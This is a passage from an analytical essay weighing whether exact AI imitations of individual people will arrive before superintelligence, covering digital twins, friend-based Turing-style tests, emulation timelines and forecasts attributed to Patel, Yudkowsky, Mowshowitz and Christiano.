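By late 2026, AI had proved major open theorems, but every published imitation of an individual was either detectable or had not faced a large, demanding test. This may be because imitating a person is harder than proving theorems, or because hardly anyone has tried and those who did used old models.

Mathematics suits AI because a program can check a proof. An AI can attempt a problem thousands of times and learn from every success, even if no human has ever solved it. No program can check what a particular woman would write to her sister. The only known correct answers are the few she has already given. Patel bases much of his forecast on AI's progress in fields where answers can be checked, and faster progress there may not carry over to imitation.

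There has also been little effort to copy a specific person perfectly. Researchers "largely abandoned" the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, according to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026). The live tests with friends were small and used models from 2024. Companies have little reason to build a machine that is exactly as slow, forgetful and opinionated as one employee, or to invest in brain emulation if emulations are unlikely ever to compete with AI built for the job, as *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues.

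Digital twins gained more from fine-tuning on people's answers than from a newer model, so old models are only part of the problem. This suggests that more effort and better data would improve imitators quickly, and that waiting for the next general model would help less.

Neglect is therefore a good explanation for why copies fail to fool friends in short chats, since their remaining mistakes, such as using too many emojis, look fixable. But an exact copy also needs information that was never recorded, so neglect is a poor explanation for how far copies are from exact.

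### Whether today's AI already counts

AI already surpasses every human at some tasks, but a program that proves theorems and can't run a small office isn't a superintelligence in Yudkowsky's sense. One could argue that superintelligence has already arrived, and that any future imitation will come after it, only by changing the meaning of the word.

Patel has argued for a year and a half that current models can't learn on the job as people do. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. He said this eleven days after publishing his forecast of superintelligence by 2030, so he doesn't generally play down what AI can do.

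An exact imitation built with today's AI would be a clear counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim. One built with a superhuman AI researcher would be harder to classify. Mowshowitz counts a system that can fully automate AI research as a form of superintelligence, but Yudkowsky's definition also requires it to excel in almost every other field. People who agree on the facts could therefore disagree about whether the imitation or superintelligence came first.

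### What would change the forecasts

The most useful evidence would come from an inexpensive test of whether friends can tell a copy from the real person. Researchers could fine-tune one of the best current models on the archives of 20 or 30 volunteers, then let the volunteers' friends ask whatever they liked for several weeks. If the friends did no better than guessing, a copy good enough for months of ordinary messaging might be only a year or two away. If they identified the copies within days, neglect would look like a much worse explanation for why good copies don't exist yet.

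A method that learned as much about a person from 1,000 messages as current methods learn from 50,000 would matter even more, because it is harder to get more records of a person than more computing power. The equivalent for emulation would be an emulated mouse that remembered what the original had learned. Neuroscientists don't expect to emulate a mouse until about 2065, so success in the 2030s would bring forward the expected date for emulating a human by decades.

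The dates for superintelligence will be easier to check. If no company has a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, the fastest forecasts will have been wrong and there will be more time to achieve imitation first. Governments or companies could also delay superintelligence deliberately. Christiano wants the labs to pause progress on algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen. A pause would help imitation come first only if it still allowed work on copying individuals, but that work needs better learning algorithms, which a pause would probably restrict.
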